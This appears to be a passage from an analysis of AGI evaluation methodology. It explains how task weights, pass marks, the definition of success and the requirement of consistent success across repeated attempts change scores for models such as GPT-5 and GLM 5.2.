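A very small change in the weights can move a system near the pass mark across it. Moving a share of the weight from one kind of task to another changes the score by that share times the difference between the system's success rates on the two. GPT-5 scores 57% with equal weights, so if the pass mark were 60%, moving three percentage points of weight from memory storage (0%) to mathematics (100%) would make it pass. Few people could confidently say that mathematics deserves 10% of the weight in a test of general intelligence rather than 13%.

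Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI, which a system can reach only by being perfect at every ability that has any weight. Changing the sizes of those weights can change how close a system seems to AGI, but not whether it qualifies. Weights also don't affect whether a system meets a minimum standard for a single kind of task.

Changing what counts as success can affect a score much more than changing the weights. Zeinali and colleagues repeated their comparison, this time against work by experts who had used AI. GLM 5.2 matched or beat that work only about half as often, so its score would be roughly 29% instead of 58%. The GDP weights had changed the same score by 0.2 points.

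Requiring consistent success also lowers the model's score a lot. When GLM 5.2 attempted every task four times, the value of the tasks on which it matched or beat the unaided expert at least once averaged $93.42. Counting only the tasks on which it succeeded all four times reduced that to $57.12. Against experts who had used AI, the same requirement reduced the value from $35.11 to $3.48.
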